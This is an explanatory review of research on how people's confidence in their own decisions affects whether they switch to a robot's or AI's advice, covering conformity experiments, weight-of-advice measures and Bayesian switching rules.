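# Decision Confidence and Deference to AI and Robot Advice

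## What do decision confidence and conformity to a machine mean?

Decision confidence, or certainty, is a person's own estimate of how likely a particular decision is to be right. Conformity is changing an answer to match that of another agent or group. Many researchers expect that the less sure people are of a decision, the more readily they will give way to a robot or AI system that disagrees. Social psychologists made the same prediction about human groups in the 1950s. Experiments with machines have since both supported and contradicted it.

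In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) built a typical trial around a simulated drone mission. A participant watched eight greyscale images flash past for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried an enemy symbol and four an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"). A humanoid robot, physically present for some participants and projected on a screen for others, then gave its own verdict. The participant answered and rated their confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Unknown to participants, the robot's verdicts were random and contradicted them half the time, whether or not they were right.

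On a disagreement trial, the adviser's answer differs from the person's first answer. The person can switch only on these trials. Switching shows conformity. It also shows reliance, which means acting on a machine's advice whether or not it is right. Overreliance is the narrower case of following the machine when it is wrong and one's own answer was right. In the first of two experiments, 135 participants got 72.1% of their first answers right. Their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed, so they gave up many more right answers than wrong ones.

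Unless people answer once before seeing the machine's advice, an experimenter cannot tell whether they moved to the machine's answer or would have given it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty used a sequential procedure, in which people answer before they see the advice, and four used a concurrent one, which has no separate stage before the advice. Some studies used both.

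### Confidence, self-confidence and trust

In theory, decision confidence is the probability that a choice was correct, as Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019) describe it in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*. However, *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* gives evidence that people's actual reports depart from this ideal. The quality of confidence ratings has two separate aspects, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers, so someone who says "70%" should be right 70% of the time. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates a person's correct answers from their wrong ones. A person who says 90 when right and 80 when wrong, but who is right only half the time, has poor calibration and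 excellent sensitivity. Participants in the drone task gave an average first rating of about 55 while being right 72% of the time. This gap does not necessarily show underconfidence, because they rated their confidence on a scale that ended at "extremely" and were not asked for a probability.

General self-confidence is a person's belief in their own ability at a task or in a domain, rated once and not decision by decision. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, call judgments of single decisions "local" and these broader beliefs "global". The two can differ. Rouault and colleagues had 29 people repeatedly judge which of two boxes held more dots. Each block of trials alternated between two versions of the task, which could be easy or hard and could come with or without feedback. At the end of the block, people chose the version they thought they had done better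 on. Feedback made no difference to their accuracy, yet they rated themselves lower without it. They even tended to choose a hard version with feedback over an easy one without, although they were right about 67% of the time on hard versions and 85% on easy ones. Rouault and colleagues also found that confidence in single decisions contributed to the overall estimate, so the two kinds of confidence are still related. Their overall estimate covered only a short block of trials, whereas a belief such as "I am good with numbers" has had years to diverge from performance.

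Local and global confidence also differ statistically. As *Sociolinguistic Context Constrains Bilingual Advantages in Metacognition* points out, local confidence yields one data point per trial, while a global self-assessment yields only one per person per task. A single rating of general self-confidence therefore cannot explain why the same person changes their answer on one trial and keeps it on the next.

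Trust is an attitude towards the machine rather than oneself, so a person can doubt their own answer and doubt the machine just as much. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition of trust: the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes this attitude from a person's view of how trustworthy the machine is, their general tendency to trust, and their trusting behaviour. People do not always rely on a machine they trust, and Raees and Papangelis note that they may have to rely on one they do not trust much. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which what people said about their trust in an aid differed substantially from how they used it.

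The confidence that a machine displays is a separate concept. An AI system may show "87% confident" next to its advice, and *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines whether such a figure moves the user's own confidence towards it. Advice without a confidence figure can also change the user's confidence. In the drone task, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident after the robot agreed and about 9 points less confident after it disagreed. Because the advice influences any rating taken after it, a test of whether confidence predicts switching has to use the rating taken before the advice.

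### Informational and normative influence

People conform for different reasons, and the classic evidence comes from experiments without machines. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked groups of seven to nine college students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one of the students in each group were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they unanimously named a wrong line. The 123 people he tested accepted the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, whereas people matching lines ordinarily make mistakes less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the 123 never accepted the wrong answer. In interviews afterwards, some of those who yielded most said they had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Others had gone along to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results, or to hide what they took to be a defect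 in themselves.

In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave these motives names. Informational influence is following others because their answers are taken as evidence about what is true. Normative influence is following others to gain approval or avoid standing out. To pull the two apart, Deutsch and Gerard ran a version of Asch's task with 101 students, some face to face with three confederates and some behind partitions, where they pressed buttons and saw the supposed answers of others as lights. Over two series of trials, people made an average of 7.08 errors in the confederates' direction when face to face and 5.92 when anonymous. When the experimenters offered theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, which gave anonymous participants a reason to feel they belonged to one, the average rose to 12.47. Normative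 pressure clearly mattered. But people still made errors when most of it was gone, and Deutsch and Gerard concluded that they were treating the others' answers as information. (Some participants had not realised that they were anonymous, so a little pressure probably remained.)

In the same paper, Deutsch and Gerard considered a person who judges which of two lines is longer, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion, and then learns that a measuring instrument they believe to be infallible gives a different answer. They thought the instrument might well influence the person, but that one could hardly call the influence normative. Researchers usually start with the same assumption about advice from software, but it is less secure for a robot with a face and a voice. In the drone task, people who rated the robot as more intelligent switched more often, which Holbrook and colleagues took as a sign that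 they were responding at least partly to its competence. However, participants gave those ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had followed it.

Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021), in *Trust Me on This One*, found a result that either motive could explain. They gave 163 people a general-knowledge quiz with an assistant that tried to make them doubt their first answers. People changed 19% of their answers when the assistant used text, 23% when it had a robotic voice and 30% when it had a human voice. Only the difference between text and human voice was statistically significant. People may have felt social pressure from the human voice, or they may have thought its advice was better informed.

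Asch's majorities are a poor model for a machine adviser, which usually stands alone. Asch's subjects erred on 3.6% of trials when they faced a single opponent, against 31.8% when they faced three. Holbrook's lone robot changed people's answers far more often than Asch's single opponent did, but people found Holbrook's task hard, whereas Asch's line comparisons were easy.

### Counting switches and measuring shifts

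When the task is a choice between fixed answers, the usual measure is the switch rate, which is the share of disagreement trials on which the person adopts the adviser's answer. If the machine disagrees with a person on 10 of 20 trials and the person takes its answer on 6 of those 10, the switch rate is 60%. The measure excludes the 10 agreement trials because there was no other answer to switch to. In the drone task, the switch rate was 58.3%. People changed their answer in only 1.2% of cases after the robot agreed, which shows that very few of the switches were just second thoughts. An average over all trials would have been near 30% and hidden how often people switched when the robot disagreed.

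When a question has more than two possible answers, people can change their answer without switching to the machine's. Schreuter and colleagues counted every change, and their assistant sometimes voiced doubt without suggesting an alternative. Their percentages measure how often people changed their answer at all, which is close to a switch rate but broader.

Numerical estimates call for a measure of degree. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from first estimate to advice that the person moves:

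weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of a person who first estimates the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, is then advised that it is 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The weight of advice is (450 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means they adopted it in full.

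The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero, so researchers drop those trials. They usually reduce values above 1 to 1, and they tend to score a move away from the advice as 0. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) points out that scoring these moves as 0 makes people look slightly more receptive than they are. It pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. Averaging two equally good estimates would require a weight of 0.5, so people generally lean towards their own.

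An average weight can also mislead because a person who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the other 30% has a mean of 0.3 without ever having compromised. Love and colleagues therefore analysed each participant separately in a task where 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours in a display with help from a machine. Averaging was the most common strategy.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

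Deutsch and Gerard stated that in human groups, the more uncertain people are that their judgment is correct, the more susceptible they are to both informational and normative influence. They also noted, though later discussions often omit it, that people who doubt the judgment of others are less open to informational influence. On a task that everyone finds hard, people may therefore doubt the adviser as much as themselves.

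They tested the idea by removing the lines before anyone answered. People made an average of 2.60 errors in the confederates' direction from memory and 2.20 with the lines in view. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and it compares two kinds of trial, not confidence ratings for single decisions. The difference also shrank or vanished when people wrote down their own answer before hearing the others. Writing it on paper cut the errors of anonymous participants from 5.92 to 1.37, while writing it on an erasable pad cut them only to 3.90. The answer–advice–answer design of modern experiments may therefore weaken the effect it is used to find, because everyone records a first answer, although a switch rate of 58.3% shows that people do not always stick to a recorded answer.

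For machines, the hypothesis is that the less confident a person is in their first answer, the more likely they are to switch to the machine's answer when the two disagree. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice should rise as confidence in the first estimate falls. This is a claim about decisions, and it compares a person's less confident answers with the same person's more confident ones. Writers often confuse it with the claim that people with low general self-confidence defer more overall, or with the claim that people favour machines over human advisers when they are uncertain.

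People can defer more on the decisions they feel less sure of even if less confident people don't defer more than others. Suppose Anna rates her confidence in most of her answers around 80 and Ben rates his around 50, and each switches twice as often on the answers they feel less sure of. Anna thinks highly of the machine and switches on 60% of the trials where it disagrees with her, while Ben doesn't think highly of it and switches on 30%. Lower confidence predicts switching within each person, but Anna is more confident than Ben and defers more. The reverse can also happen, since unsure people might defer more overall, regardless of how they feel about a given answer. An analysis that pools everyone's trials cannot distinguish these cases, because a low rating may come from an unsure moment, an unsure person, or someone who simply uses the bottom half of the scale.

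Testing the claim about advisers requires a comparison with a human who gives the same advice on the same task, which most experiments with machines lack. If switching rises from 20% on confident answers to 60% on unsure ones with both advisers, uncertainty increases deference but does not favour the machine. If people follow the machine more often by the same margin at every level of confidence, they prefer it for some reason other than uncertainty. One such reason can be the type of task. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people preferred a human adviser for reading emotions in photographs and an AI adviser for arithmetic. The paper also distinguishes asking for advice from using it, so a person who picks the machine as adviser when unsure has not yet deferred to it. The drone experiment had no human adviser, so it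 cannot show that a person in the robot's place would have had less effect.

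## Why would uncertainty make people defer to a machine?

The idea that doubt makes people turn to others is older than research on machine advice. In *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954), the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. According to the encyclopedia entry *Social Comparison Processes*, he thought that people first try to do this by objective, non-social means and are likely to compare themselves with others when no such means are available. For example, someone with a tape measure can check a guess about a table's length without asking a friend.

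Festinger's theory explains why people with no firm basis for an answer would look at someone else's, but not how much they will defer to it. It is also unclear whether a machine counts as a measuring instrument or as another opinion. The theory implies that people who see it as an instrument will consult it first, even when they feel fairly sure, while those who see it as an opinion will consult it only when they have nothing objective to go on.

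### Copying when uncertain

Biologists and anthropologists who study social learning (learning from other individuals) reached a similar idea by comparing the advantages and disadvantages of copying. Copying saves the effort of finding things out, but it only works if somebody else has found them out. If everyone only copied, the population would be acting on old information. Theorists therefore expect natural selection to favour selective copying, and one rule they have proposed is "copy when uncertain". Rats choosing between two unfamiliar foods, for example, prefer the one they smell on another rat's breath, but the smell influences them much less when they already know the foods.

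Kendal, Boogert and colleagues (2018), in *Social Learning Strategies*, report growing evidence that humans and other animals are selective about what, when and whom they copy. They also point out that individuals' strategies do not necessarily match the pattern in a population, so a group can appear to copy when uncertain even if many of its members do not. The rat experiments also differ from advice experiments because a rat facing two new foods knows nothing about either, whereas a person in an advice experiment has usually formed an answer and may doubt it only a little.

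In *Who Knows?*, Heyes notes that researchers describe rules such as "copy when uncertain" as if individuals applied them voluntarily. Heyes proposes that two different psychological systems underlie selective copying. If some copying happens without awareness of doubt, people could copy more on hard problems without reporting lower confidence when they copy.

### The switching rule

*A Bayesian approach to the evolution of social learning* (Perreault, Moya and Boyd, 2012) combines individual and social learning in a single model, whereas researchers had long modelled them as separate alternatives. The model uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and counts another individual's behaviour as evidence. The weaker a person's own evidence, the more a given piece of advice changes their belief, so a tendency to copy others when uncertain follows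 from Bayes' rule.

The same arithmetic gives an exact rule for a choice between two answers, one of which is right. Let c be a person's confidence in their own answer, and let m be how accurate they believe the machine to be. Suppose also that the machine's errors are independent of theirs, meaning that it is no more likely to be wrong when they are wrong. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, which leaves two possibilities:

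person right and machine wrong: c × (1 − m)

machine right and person wrong: m × (1 − c)

The person's confidence in their original answer should now be the first probability divided by the sum of both:

confidence after disagreement = c(1 − m) / [c(1 − m) + m(1 − c)]

They should switch if this is below 50%, which happens when m(1 − c) is greater than c(1 − m). Multiplying out gives m − cm > c − cm, and the cm terms cancel to leave m > c. They should therefore switch when they believe the machine's accuracy is higher than their confidence in their own answer.

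If a person is 60% confident in each of 100 decisions and believes a machine is 80% accurate, they should expect to be right while the machine is wrong on 12 decisions, and wrong while the machine is right on 32. They are right in only 12 of these 44 disagreements, so when the machine disagrees, their confidence should fall from 60% to about 27%, and they should switch to its answer. If they start at 90% confidence, the corresponding numbers are 18 and 8, so their confidence should fall only to about 69%, and they should keep their own answer.

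Some AI systems display a confidence figure with each answer, so people may believe the AI is more accurate on some answers than on others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) derived the best policy for deciding when to defer, assuming the person is perfectly calibrated. The person should keep their own answer unless the AI's displayed confidence reaches a switch point, where the AI is as likely to be right as they are. The switch point rises with the person's confidence. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time when it displays high confidence and 60% of the time when it displays low confidence. Someone who is 75% sure should defer in the first case but not in the second. Li and Steyvers conclude that someone performing at chance should always defer.

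People gain from deferring selectively, and a formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how much. It assumes that people never change their answer when the AI agrees with them:

final accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)aH

Here h is the person's accuracy and a is the AI's. H is the share of right advice that people accept when their own answer was wrong, and F is the share of wrong advice they accept when their own answer was right. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. Someone who switches on a random half of disagreements has H and F both equal to 0.5 and is right 75% of the time, which is worse than always following the AI. If their confidence helps them accept 80% of the right advice and only 20% of the wrong advice, they are right about 86% of the time, which is better than either they or the AI would do alone. This requires good metacognitive sensitivity,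 because people whose confidence is unrelated to whether they are right cannot use it to tell which advice to accept.

### When the rule predicts no visible link

The switching rule has a sharp threshold, and an experiment can miss it if nearly all the participants' ratings fall on one side of it. The table shows, for three beliefs about the machine, how confident a person is in their original answer after the machine disagrees and what they should do.

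| Confidence before disagreement | Machine believed to guess (50%) | Machine believed 80% accurate | Machine believed 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60%, keep | 27%, switch | 7%, switch |
| 75% | 75%, keep | 43%, switch | 14%, switch |
| 90% | 90%, keep | 69%, keep | 32%, switch |
| 99% | 99%, keep | 96%, keep | 84%, keep |

People who believe the machine is 95% accurate should switch on nearly every answer, and people who believe it is guessing should never switch. In both cases a plot of switching against confidence would be almost flat, even though everyone was following the rule. A flat plot therefore refutes the account only if the experimenter has also measured what people believe about the machine. Without that measurement, the account is also too easy to defend, because a suitable belief could explain almost any switch rate. Once beliefs are measured, the account predicts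 that each person will switch on the answers where their confidence was below their own estimate of the machine's accuracy. Confidence ratings taken after the advice can also help, because someone who switches from both a 60% answer and a 90% answer, thinking the machine is 95% accurate, should still end up surer of the first switch than of the second.

The link can even reverse if people think that questions they find hard are hard for the machine too. Suppose someone is 90% sure of their answers to easy questions and believes the machine is 95% accurate on them, but is 60% sure on hard questions and believes the machine is 55% accurate. They should switch to the machine's answer on the easy questions and keep their own on the hard ones. Deutsch and Gerard's remark that people can doubt others' judgment as well as their own has the same implication.

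People's confidence in their own answers may affect what they believe about a machine. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people who get no feedback judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them, and that they learn more about the adviser when they feel sure of their own answer. If someone is 80% sure and an unknown adviser disagrees, they can infer that the adviser has only a 20% chance of being right. High confidence would then make people keep their answer when an adviser disagrees and trust that adviser less in future.

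Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people make 500 judgments about which of two boxes held more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers who had human faces and recorded voices. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half of the participants never learned whether their answers were right, yet the more accurate advisers still influenced them more. Their explicit trust ratings also favored the more accurate advisers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

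Counting agreements is a cruder method that makes good advisers look worse than they are. A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time on only 62% of trials (56% where both are right and 6% where both are wrong). If the person takes 62% as the adviser's accuracy, they will keep many answers they should give up. An adviser that shares the person's mistakes will agree more often and look better than it is. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone task, the robot agreed with people only half the time, so anyone who judged it purely by agreement would have put its accuracy at 50% and never switched. Participants often switched, so they either had other reasons to think the robot accurate or were not following the rule.

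### Trust minus self-confidence

Research on industrial automation produced a similar comparison. An operator can often run a process by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. In 1994 John Lee and Neville Moray argued that operators hand over control when their trust in the automation exceeds their confidence in their own manual control. The idea grew out of experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant that Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had described. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, put the comparison into an equation:

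preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

In Gao and Lee's model, trust and self-confidence change gradually because each new value combines the previous value with the operator's current belief about what the automation, or their own manual control, can do. The operator switches to automation when trust exceeds self-confidence by more than a threshold, which Gao and Lee set at 0.27 to match their data, and returns to manual control only when self-confidence exceeds trust by more than the same amount. An operator with trust of 0.8 and self-confidence of 0.6 will therefore stay with whichever they are already using, because the difference is only 0.2. Two operators with identical attitudes can behave differently because of what they were doing before.

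Operators who leave a process to the automation also learn nothing new about their own skill, so low self-confidence can persist without fresh evidence for it.

Self-confidence in this model means confidence in one's ability to run a process, not in a particular answer. This makes it closer to general self-confidence, although Gao and Lee treat it as a state that varies from moment to moment. Trust is likewise an emotional response to the automation's capability, not an estimated probability. The shared idea is that whether self-doubt leads to reliance depends on how people's confidence in themselves compares with their view of the machine. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar result for chatbots. People relied on advice less when they were more confident in their own planning and more when they were more confident in the AI.

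### Other explanations

Many psychologists think that people give their own opinion too much weight compared with advice, which is called egocentric discounting. The low average weight of advice that Bailey and colleagues found fits this. Moderate discounting would not remove the link between confidence and switching. If people treat a machine they believe is 80% accurate as if it were 65% accurate, their threshold falls from 80% to 65%, but they still switch on the answers they are least confident in. The link disappears only if they discount the machine so heavily that they hardly ever switch, which did not happen in the drone task.

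Overconfidence can look like discounting. Pescetelli (2017), in *On the Use of Metacognitive Signals to Navigate the Social World*, found that people were overconfident compared with a Bayesian standard. Someone who feels 85% sure but is right only 70% of the time will reject a machine they believe is 80% accurate, and this follows the switching rule. Researchers can detect overconfidence by comparing confidence ratings with accuracy. To detect discounting, they also need to know how accurate the person thinks the machine is.

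People may also follow machines to save effort. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley list mental workload, trust and risk among the influences on whether people use automation. In an experiment described in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped declining to answer. They became more confident but less accurate, because the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy partly restored their own judgment, so they had been able to use it all along. The paper suggests that when a fluent answer is available, people feel ready to respond while knowing less themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian account, in which advice that conflicts with a person's tentative belief should normally make them less sure.

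Effort can also reduce reliance. Lee and See note in *Trust in automation* that operators may trust a system but still not use it because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

People might also defer to save effort. This could produce the same correlation as the switching rule, since hard questions make people unsure and also take more work to answer. Varying the workload or the payment for accuracy while keeping the questions the same would help separate the two explanations. Saving effort probably matters less in experiments where people answer before they see the advice, because they have already done most of the work.

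Different kinds of uncertainty may also have different effects. Ciranka and van den Bos (2020), in *A Bayesian Model of Social Influence under Risk and Uncertainty*, distinguish risk, where people know the odds but not the outcome, from uncertainty, where they lack information about the odds. They asked 61 people aged 18 to 26 to choose between a certain five points and a gamble for 8, 20 or 50 points. In the risk condition, participants saw a jar of 100 marbles whose colours showed the odds of winning. In the uncertainty condition, they saw only nine draws from the jar. On some blocks, the researchers also showed each participant the choices of an earlier participant, picked because that person gambled more often.

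Participants gambled on 41.9% of trials when choosing alone, 51.3% when the adviser had gambled, and 36.8% when the adviser had chosen the safe option, although the statistical results were also consistent with safe advice having no effect. The adviser influenced participants more when they had seen only nine draws than when they knew the odds.

Ciranka and van den Bos explain this with a model that treats advice as extra marbles the person has seen. Suppose someone has seen three winning marbles and six losing ones, and so estimates a 33% chance of winning. If they treat a recommendation to gamble as worth 2.4 winning marbles, the average weight in the experiment, their estimate rises to 47%. If they had seen 30 winning and 60 losing marbles, the same recommendation would raise their estimate only to 35%.

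People gave one piece of advice an average weight of 2.4, more than they gave one marble they had seen for themselves. This was not necessarily too much weight, and so need not contradict egocentric discounting, because another person's considered choice may well be worth more than a single marble. In the model's estimates, people with vaguer beliefs about the odds also followed the adviser more. This correlation was clear in the risk condition (0.45) but weaker and inconclusive in the uncertainty condition (0.26), and it compares different people, not the same person's more and less certain choices. Ciranka and van den Bos cite an investment experiment by Delfino, Marengo and Ploner that found less social influence under greater uncertainty.

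The adviser in the marble task was a person, but the distinction also applies to machines. Someone unsure of a country's capital has a reason to defer to a machine, which may have the information they lack. They have no such reason when predicting a fair coin toss, because they already know the odds and the machine cannot improve on them. A person could report 50% confidence in both cases, so the rating alone would not show whether they had a reason to defer.

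## Do unsure people give way to robots more often?

The most direct evidence that unsure people give way to robots more often comes from the two drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, who asked people how confident they were before the robot gave its answer. People had felt much less sure of the answers they gave up than of those they kept. Most other robot experiments compare hard questions with easy ones without recording confidence in each answer, so they provide less evidence about how unsure people felt.

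### The drone experiments

Each participant completed 12 trials. Holbrook and colleagues first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so always withdrawing was not a safe choice. They had tested the images used in the trials beforehand to make the task neither too easy nor too hard, because participants would have no reason to defer if they felt certain and no reason to resist if they were guessing. The robot described itself as fallible and told participants that the final decision was theirs. Participants did not find out during the task whether their answers were right.

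The first experiment tested 135 undergraduates in a laboratory. The second tested 423 people online in the United States, with an average age of 42. It compared three robots. One was the animated humanoid from the first experiment. Another was a plain machine with cameras that made the same remarks as the humanoid. The third looked like the plain machine, but once the trials began it only displayed its verdict in a text box.

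| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Switch rate | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers changed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| First confidence in answers people kept despite disagreement | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| First confidence in answers people switched | 48.9 | 50.0 |
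| Change in confidence: robot agreed, answer kept | +16 | +16 |
| Change in confidence: robot disagreed, answer kept | −9.5 | −8.4 |
| Change in confidence: robot disagreed, answer switched | −0.5 | +4.0 |

People gave way less often when they felt fairly sure, but they still gave way a lot. In both experiments, they had rated their confidence about 17 points higher for answers they kept than for answers they switched. This gap is fairly large, but the two sets of ratings overlapped a good deal. If both sets were bell-shaped and equally spread out, the published averages and spreads suggest that people in the first experiment switched on about 80% of the answers they rated 30 and 37% of those they rated 80. For the second experiment, the rough estimates are 84% and 51%.

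Confidence does not explain why people switched more in the second experiment. Average initial confidence was almost the same in both experiments (55 and 56), although the online participants were less accurate. They may have thought more highly of the robot or taken less care, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to tell.

The robot's appearance and speech made little difference. People switched on 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text-only machine. Most of the influence evidently did not depend on a face or spoken reactions, which suggests that people treated the robot's verdict as information.

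Participants in the second experiment also rated how well they and the robot could do the task, from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"). On average they gave the robot 3.78 and themselves 2.85. The more capable they thought the robot was compared with themselves, the more they switched, as the switching rule predicts. But they gave these ratings, like the intelligence ratings, only after the task.

People who switched ended up about as confident in the new answer as they had been in the old one. Holbrook and colleagues concluded that these people gave way while still doubting that the robot was right. Switching despite this doubt can be reasonable. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer, and believes the robot is right 69% of the time, should switch if the robot disagrees and then be 60% sure of the robot's answer.

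### How strong is the drone evidence?

The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no information about whether a person was wrong. An accurate adviser would disagree mostly when people had made a mistake, and people tend to be less sure of their mistakes. Unsure answers would then meet with more disagreement, so counting changes over all trials would show a link between low confidence and changed answers even if people ignored their own doubts. The random design rules this out. Another strength is that people rated their confidence before the robot gave its verdict.

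The comparison is weaker because it pools everyone's answers. Holbrook and colleagues grouped the answers by whether people later kept or switched them, then averaged the earlier confidence ratings in each group. The gap could arise because unsure people switched more overall or because each person switched more when unsure.

A statistical model that allows for differences between people can separate these possibilities, and Holbrook and colleagues fitted such models. Their main models predicted switching from whether the robot agreed, the type of robot, whether the first answer was "enemy" or "ally", and whether it was right, but not from how confident people were in that answer. They modeled confidence only as an outcome, looking at how far it rose or fell. The paper therefore does not test whether the same person switched more often when less sure, although the data are public and other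 researchers could do so.

The accuracy figures provide an indirect check. People are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so if they switch mainly when unsure, they should switch mainly when wrong. If people in the first experiment had switched at the same 58.3% rate whether their first answer was right or wrong, about 46% of their final answers would have been right after a disagreement. In fact 53.8% were, so their switches were better than random. In the second experiment, random switching would have left about 45% right, but only 41.3% were. This is hard to reconcile with Holbrook and colleagues' model, in which people in the second experiment switched more often when their first answer was wrong. Both could be true if first answers were unusually accurate on the trials where the robot disagreed, but the paper does not report first-answer accuracy for those trials.

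The experimenters also did not vary confidence themselves. Some images were probably harder to remember than others, and people may have thought a robot with cameras would be especially useful for those. If so, they would have switched more on hard images because of what they believed about the robot, and their low confidence would have been only a sign that the image was hard. Every adviser was also a machine, so the 17-point gap might be just as large with a human partner.

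### Robots in place of Asch's majority

*A peer pressure experiment* (2014), by Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues, repeated Asch's experiment with groups of humans or robots and varied how hard the questions were. Participants matched lines and formed the past tense of English verbs. They conformed to the humans but not to the robots, and they conformed more when the questions were ambiguous. The ambiguity result covers the experiment as a whole, so it doesn't show that uncertainty makes people defer to robots. According to *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant’s Gender Influence Conformity Effect*, by Shiomi and Hagita, the robots in that experiment had no significant effect even on the difficult items.

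The same team describes the procedure in more detail in a paper on language, *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016). Four human or robot confederates answered before the participant. In the line task, the confederates always chose a wrong line. In the verb task, they always used the regular "-ed" ending, even for verbs like "run". Each person had a different verb, so participants could copy the pattern but not the word. They copied the pattern from the humans but not from the robots.

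In another line-judging experiment, people conformed slightly to human, robot and computer partners. They conformed more when the task was ambiguous, regardless of the type of partner. So ambiguity can increase deference to a machine, but it did not do so consistently across these experiments.

Shiomi and Hagita made the lines very hard to tell apart, with differences of only 1 to 3 millimetres. They tested 54 people with groups of two, four or six small humanoid robots, which all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. People went along with six robots significantly more often than with two or four. However, no one did the task without robots, and people would have made some of the same mistakes alone because the lines were so similar.

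In a similar experiment by Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues, adults resisted a group of robots that gave wrong answers about lines, while children gave in (Bielefeld University, 2018). The children may have been less sure of what they saw or more inclined to believe robots. The ambiguity of the lines cannot explain the difference, because both groups had the same kind of task.

### A game without a right answer

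In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) thought that the earlier experiments had failed because the robots' answers were obviously wrong. People who can see the right answer don't need a robot's opinion, and a robot that gets an easy question wrong seems untrustworthy. The researchers therefore chose a game with no objectively right answer.

Thirty people played 20 rounds of a version of the card game Dixit with three small snowman-shaped robots. In each round, players heard a word, such as "irony", and picked whichever of six whimsical drawings fitted it best. They could then change their choice before another robot, acting as game master, announced the "correct" card. Before making their final choice, half the participants saw how many players had chosen each card, while the other half saw only the cards. In six critical rounds, all three robots picked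 the same plausible card, always a different one from the participant's.

The 15 participants who saw the robots' choices switched to the robots' card on 29% of the critical rounds (26 of 90), compared with 6% (5 of 90) for the 15 who did not. The 6% rate measures how often people would have switched to that card anyway, a baseline that many advice experiments lack.

Salomons and colleagues asked participants whether they had ever changed their answers because of the robots. One said they had done so once, when they were unsure and the robots all seemed sure. Another said they had been "on the fence". Of the participants who had seen the robots' choices, 69% said they had switched because they thought the robots were smarter or that a group was more likely to be right. None gave peer pressure as the reason. But in a separate rating, they reported more pressure from the robots than participants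 who had not seen the choices, and those who felt more pressure switched more.

The critical round with the word "control" seemed less ambiguous than the rest. Every participant picked a drawing of a hand holding a tornado, and no one switched. Salomons and colleagues took this as a sign that people followed the robots only when they were unsure. That may be right, but this was only one round, and the fifth of six. By then many participants had seen the robots choose a wrong card, which made them less willing to follow. People switched again on 55% of the next critical rounds after a switch that turned out to be right, but on only 29% after one that turned out to be wrong. Some participants may therefore have refused to switch on "control" because they had lost trust in the robots.

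*A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* (Salomons, Sebo and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with 63 people, concluded that robots can cause both informational conformity, where people go along because they think the group is right, and normative conformity, where they go along to avoid standing out. This matters for the uncertainty hypothesis because someone who switches to avoid standing out may still feel quite sure of their first answer. Switching for this reason may be easier in a game without a right answer, since going along with the group doesn't mean saying anything false.

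### Why ambiguity is only a stand-in for uncertainty

Ambiguity, a property of the question, is different from the uncertainty of the person answering it. Beckner and colleagues first tested 107 sets of lines on people working alone. They labelled the 15 sets that produced the most errors "ambiguous", and took the unambiguous ones from sets on which people had made at most one mistake. These error counts don't measure how unsure people felt, because people can be confident in a wrong answer, as almost everyone is with a good visual illusion.

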